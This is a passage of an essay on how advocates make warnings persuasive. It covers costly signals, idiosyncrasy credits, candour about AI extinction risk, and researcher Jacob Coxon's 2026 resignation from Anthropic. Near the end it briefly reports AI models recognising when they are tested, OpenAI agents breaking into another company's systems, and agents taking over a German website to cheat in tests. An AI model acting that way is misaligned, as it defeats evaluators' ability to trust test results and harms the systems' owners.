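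Yet extreme protesters can help other groups that share their cause. In 2022 Willer, Feinberg and Brent Simpson reported two experiments on animal rights and climate change, with 2,772 participants. People supported a moderate group more when its movement also included a group with radical tactics, because the moderates seemed more reasonable by comparison. Radical aims without radical tactics didn't have this effect.

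Both results can be true, since a protester who blocks a road can damage her own group's standing while improving another group's. But she can't rely on this, because the public has to tell the groups apart, and outsiders may see a small, unfamiliar movement as a single group. An advocate's protest for a safety law might lose the law more support than it helps more moderate campaigners gain.

These studies suggest that an act makes a warning more persuasive when the advocate bears the burden herself and does what she is asking others to do, as when someone who recommends masks wears one. Falkovich's month of dry food, or keeping the grandchildren away from their grandparents in early 2020, would be in this group. Acts that burden other people, or that they might take as an accusation, are more likely to make the warning less persuasive. Changes to a retirement plan are harder to classify,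 because an advocate isn't usually asking anyone else to stop saving. They may show that she is sincere without giving a listener a useful example to follow.

None of the experiments used a danger that the advocate herself thought would probably not happen. Someone who installs solar panels, for example, expects the sun to shine. If listeners take an advocate's precautions as a sign that she is certain of the danger, the precautions could make her seem sincere but wrong.

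### Idiosyncrasy credits and weirdness points

Groups tolerate strange behaviour from some members that they wouldn't accept from others. In 1958 the psychologist Edwin Hollander suggested that people earn "idiosyncrasy credits" by being useful to a group and doing what it expects. They spend the credits when they deviate, and anyone who runs out loses influence or has to leave. He later placed an accomplice, who was nearly always right, in small groups solving problems. The groups followed the accomplice's suggestions more readily if he had kept to their rules at first than if he had broken them from the start.

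On this theory, Szilard had few credits with the company whose graphite he wanted, so he tried to use Fermi's by inviting the company's research director to lunch with Fermi. The reputation trap works similarly, since a scientist who takes up a discredited subject can quickly use up the credit she has earned elsewhere.

Peter Wildeford, a member of the effective altruism movement, turned the idea into advice in a 2014 post, "You have a set amount of 'weirdness points'. Spend them wisely." He argued that if you urge your friends to give away half their income, become vegans, sign up for cryonics and support open borders, they will probably resist all of it. He thought you might make some progress by choosing one of these causes and looking conventional in other ways. He admitted that the evidence for this wasn't very strong.

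The title's "set amount" is the weakest part. People gain credit if their strange claims turn out to be right, as happened to some of those who worried early about COVID-19. They also lose less credit for a claim as more respectable people make it. The loss depends on the audience too, since one official may stop listening to an advocate because of her views on cryonics while a colleague shares them.

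Someone who always conforms first may also never get round to disagreeing. In 1969 the psychologist Serge Moscovici and his colleagues had pairs of accomplices join groups of four volunteers and call blue slides green. The volunteers said green in about 8 per cent of their answers when the accomplices did so every time, and in about 1 per cent when the accomplices were inconsistent. The consistent accomplices therefore had a little influence, even though they had earned no credit beforehand. But more than nine answers in ten stayed the same, and nobody had anything to lose by getting a colour wrong.

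Being odd can also attract people. Someone who already suspects that the experts are too calm may look for an advocate who says so, and may become a more committed supporter than a listener won over by careful understatement. Committed supporters can have more influence than a large but passive public. Attari and colleagues cite research finding that legislators respond far more to organised activists than to public opinion. But a movement of people who like unpopular ideas may find it harder to persuade everyone else.

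### Should an advocate play down her fears?

Suppose an advocate thinks there is a ten per cent chance that AI will kill everyone, and she is about to meet an official who has never considered the possibility. She could talk about fraud and cyberattacks, mention "severe risks" and leave out extinction. The official might then support measures that are worth having at almost any probability of extinction, such as a $10 billion research programme, and keep answering her emails.

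Nate Soares thinks people in her position should say what they believe. In his 2025 essay "A case for courage when speaking of AI danger", he argues that listeners will treat her fear as shameful if she seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take the danger seriously if she speaks as though it is obviously serious. He also points out that prominent scientists and the heads of AI companies have acknowledged the danger, so she needn't sound apologetic.

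This claim about conversation is plausible, but Soares supports it mainly with his own experience. Some experimental evidence suggests that advocates worry too much about frankness. PsyPost's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017) describes a study of a fictional scientist's Facebook statements. Five of six kinds of advocacy did not harm the scientist's credibility. The exception was a call for more nuclear power stations, which suggests that listeners object more to particular proposals than to advocacy in general. But most Americans had heard of climate change by 2017, so the study can't show how an official would react to hearing about human extinction for the first time.

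Understatement also makes experts less useful. If some think the chance is 10 per cent, others think it is 0.1 per cent, and all say "a small but serious risk", an official can't tell whether the risk is high enough to justify an expensive precaution. He may also be reassured by how calm they sound, just as the students in the smoky room were reassured by each other's calm. If he later finds out what they said in private, he has good reason to distrust them.

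An advocate can be candid without bringing up everything she believes or sounding more certain than she is. If she puts the probability at ten per cent, candour includes saying that the catastrophe probably won't happen. She can tell the official this, then argue for the research programme using the superforecasters' much lower figure, explaining that her own is higher. This can also fit Wildeford's advice to choose which odd belief to risk one's credibility on, since an advocate who cares most about extinction could reasonably choose her belief about that.

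### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he didn't claim it was fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't be deciding on their own whether to build such systems.

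His most quoted line was that the developers of AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. He added that this was not a marketing stunt. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports him saying that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing" in the press to sound sensible but express fear in private. So he was accusing them of the understatement that Soares wants people to give up.

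Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. (Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend.) Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, also supported Coxon in a personal capacity.

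Coxon's deadline was the end of the decade, a little over four years away, while Hubinger's figure covered the next ten years. If the risk were spread evenly, Hubinger's 10 per cent would mean a little over 4 per cent by the end of 2030. The two men may not disagree, since "could" is compatible with either number, but neither was saying that AI would probably kill everyone by 2030.

The next day Coxon told Axios that he had also given up money by leaving after four months, two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes him as saying he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still had shares in OpenAI.

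This was a costly signal, and it counts against the suspicion that people warn of extinction to make AI companies look powerful. The OpenAI shares weaken that evidence a little. But International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that he also suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable, which would be unlikely to raise the value of those shares.

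### What the experiments would have predicted

The research on costly signals implies that people should find Coxon more sincere once they learn what he gave up. Some of the press coverage fits this prediction. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* contrasts him with researchers who left other companies after collecting their shares, and says that warnings become harder to dismiss when people give up money to make them. But the shares can't explain why the warning spread so widely, because his post already had more than 115 million views when Axios published the news about them.

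Coxon had spent three years helping to make AI more powerful, which a listener might have held against him. In the climate experiments, people judged a researcher who had cut his emissions by his current behaviour, so they would probably also forgive someone who had stopped building AI. His claim about his colleagues' private fears resembles what participants overheard in the solar experiment, where a person's private opinion mattered more to them than his behaviour. But readers of Coxon's post had to take his word for what his colleagues said.

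Hubinger puts the probability of catastrophe above 10 per cent and still works at Anthropic, so the experiments on inconsistency suggest that people would trust him less than Coxon. But he had just told the public that his employer had no plan for the problem, and an insincere employee would have little reason to say so. If people judge advocates by what they think those advocates believe, that admission may have helped his credibility more than his job hurt it.

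Minson and Monin's work suggests that the colleagues who stayed would resent Coxon's resignation, because it criticised them most directly. But Hubinger and Marks responded by agreeing with him. They may not be typical, since people who felt insulted had good reasons not to argue with him in public. Coxon also made it easier for colleagues to agree by telling Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He was worried that pressure to race would make it cut corners later.

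The disbelief is harder to explain. In the climate experiments, modest changes were enough to make an advocate credible. But Coxon gave up his job, his career and his shares, and some critics still said a sincere believer would have turned to violence. No decent act by an advocate would satisfy these critics, so their demands shouldn't influence how she acts.

A listener can accept that Coxon is sincere and still ask for evidence that he is right. Suppose the listener starts out thinking Coxon is as likely to be sincere as not. Suppose also that one in five sincere researchers would leave just before their shares vested, but only one in fifty insincere ones would. Coxon's departure should then make the listener about 91 per cent sure that he is sincere. But sincere people can be wrong, so the listener might put the chance of catastrophe at 3 per cent if Coxon is sincere and 1 per cent if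 he isn't. His overall estimate of that chance then rises only from 2 per cent to about 2.8 per cent.

To persuade the listener much further, Coxon would have to give him evidence about AI itself. He offered some in interviews, saying that models now routinely recognise when researchers are testing them and mentioning OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems. But he also told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, so this evidence only indirectly supports his forecast, which depends on AI learning to improve itself faster than people can supervise it.

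He did propose one plan, the temporary ban. But a ban needs much more justification than a research programme, and giving up shares is not evidence of whether a ban would work.

NDTV thought it was too early to know whether the resignation would change anything at Anthropic or in the industry. Even later polls and laws would be hard to attribute to Coxon. That same week, newspapers were reporting that a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German website and used it to cheat in tests. Anyone who grew more worried about AI that September could have been reacting to either story. To measure how giving up the shares affected the persuasiveness of his warning, a researcher could show his post to two groups, tell only one what he gave up, and ask both how likely they think the catastrophe is and whether they would support the ban.
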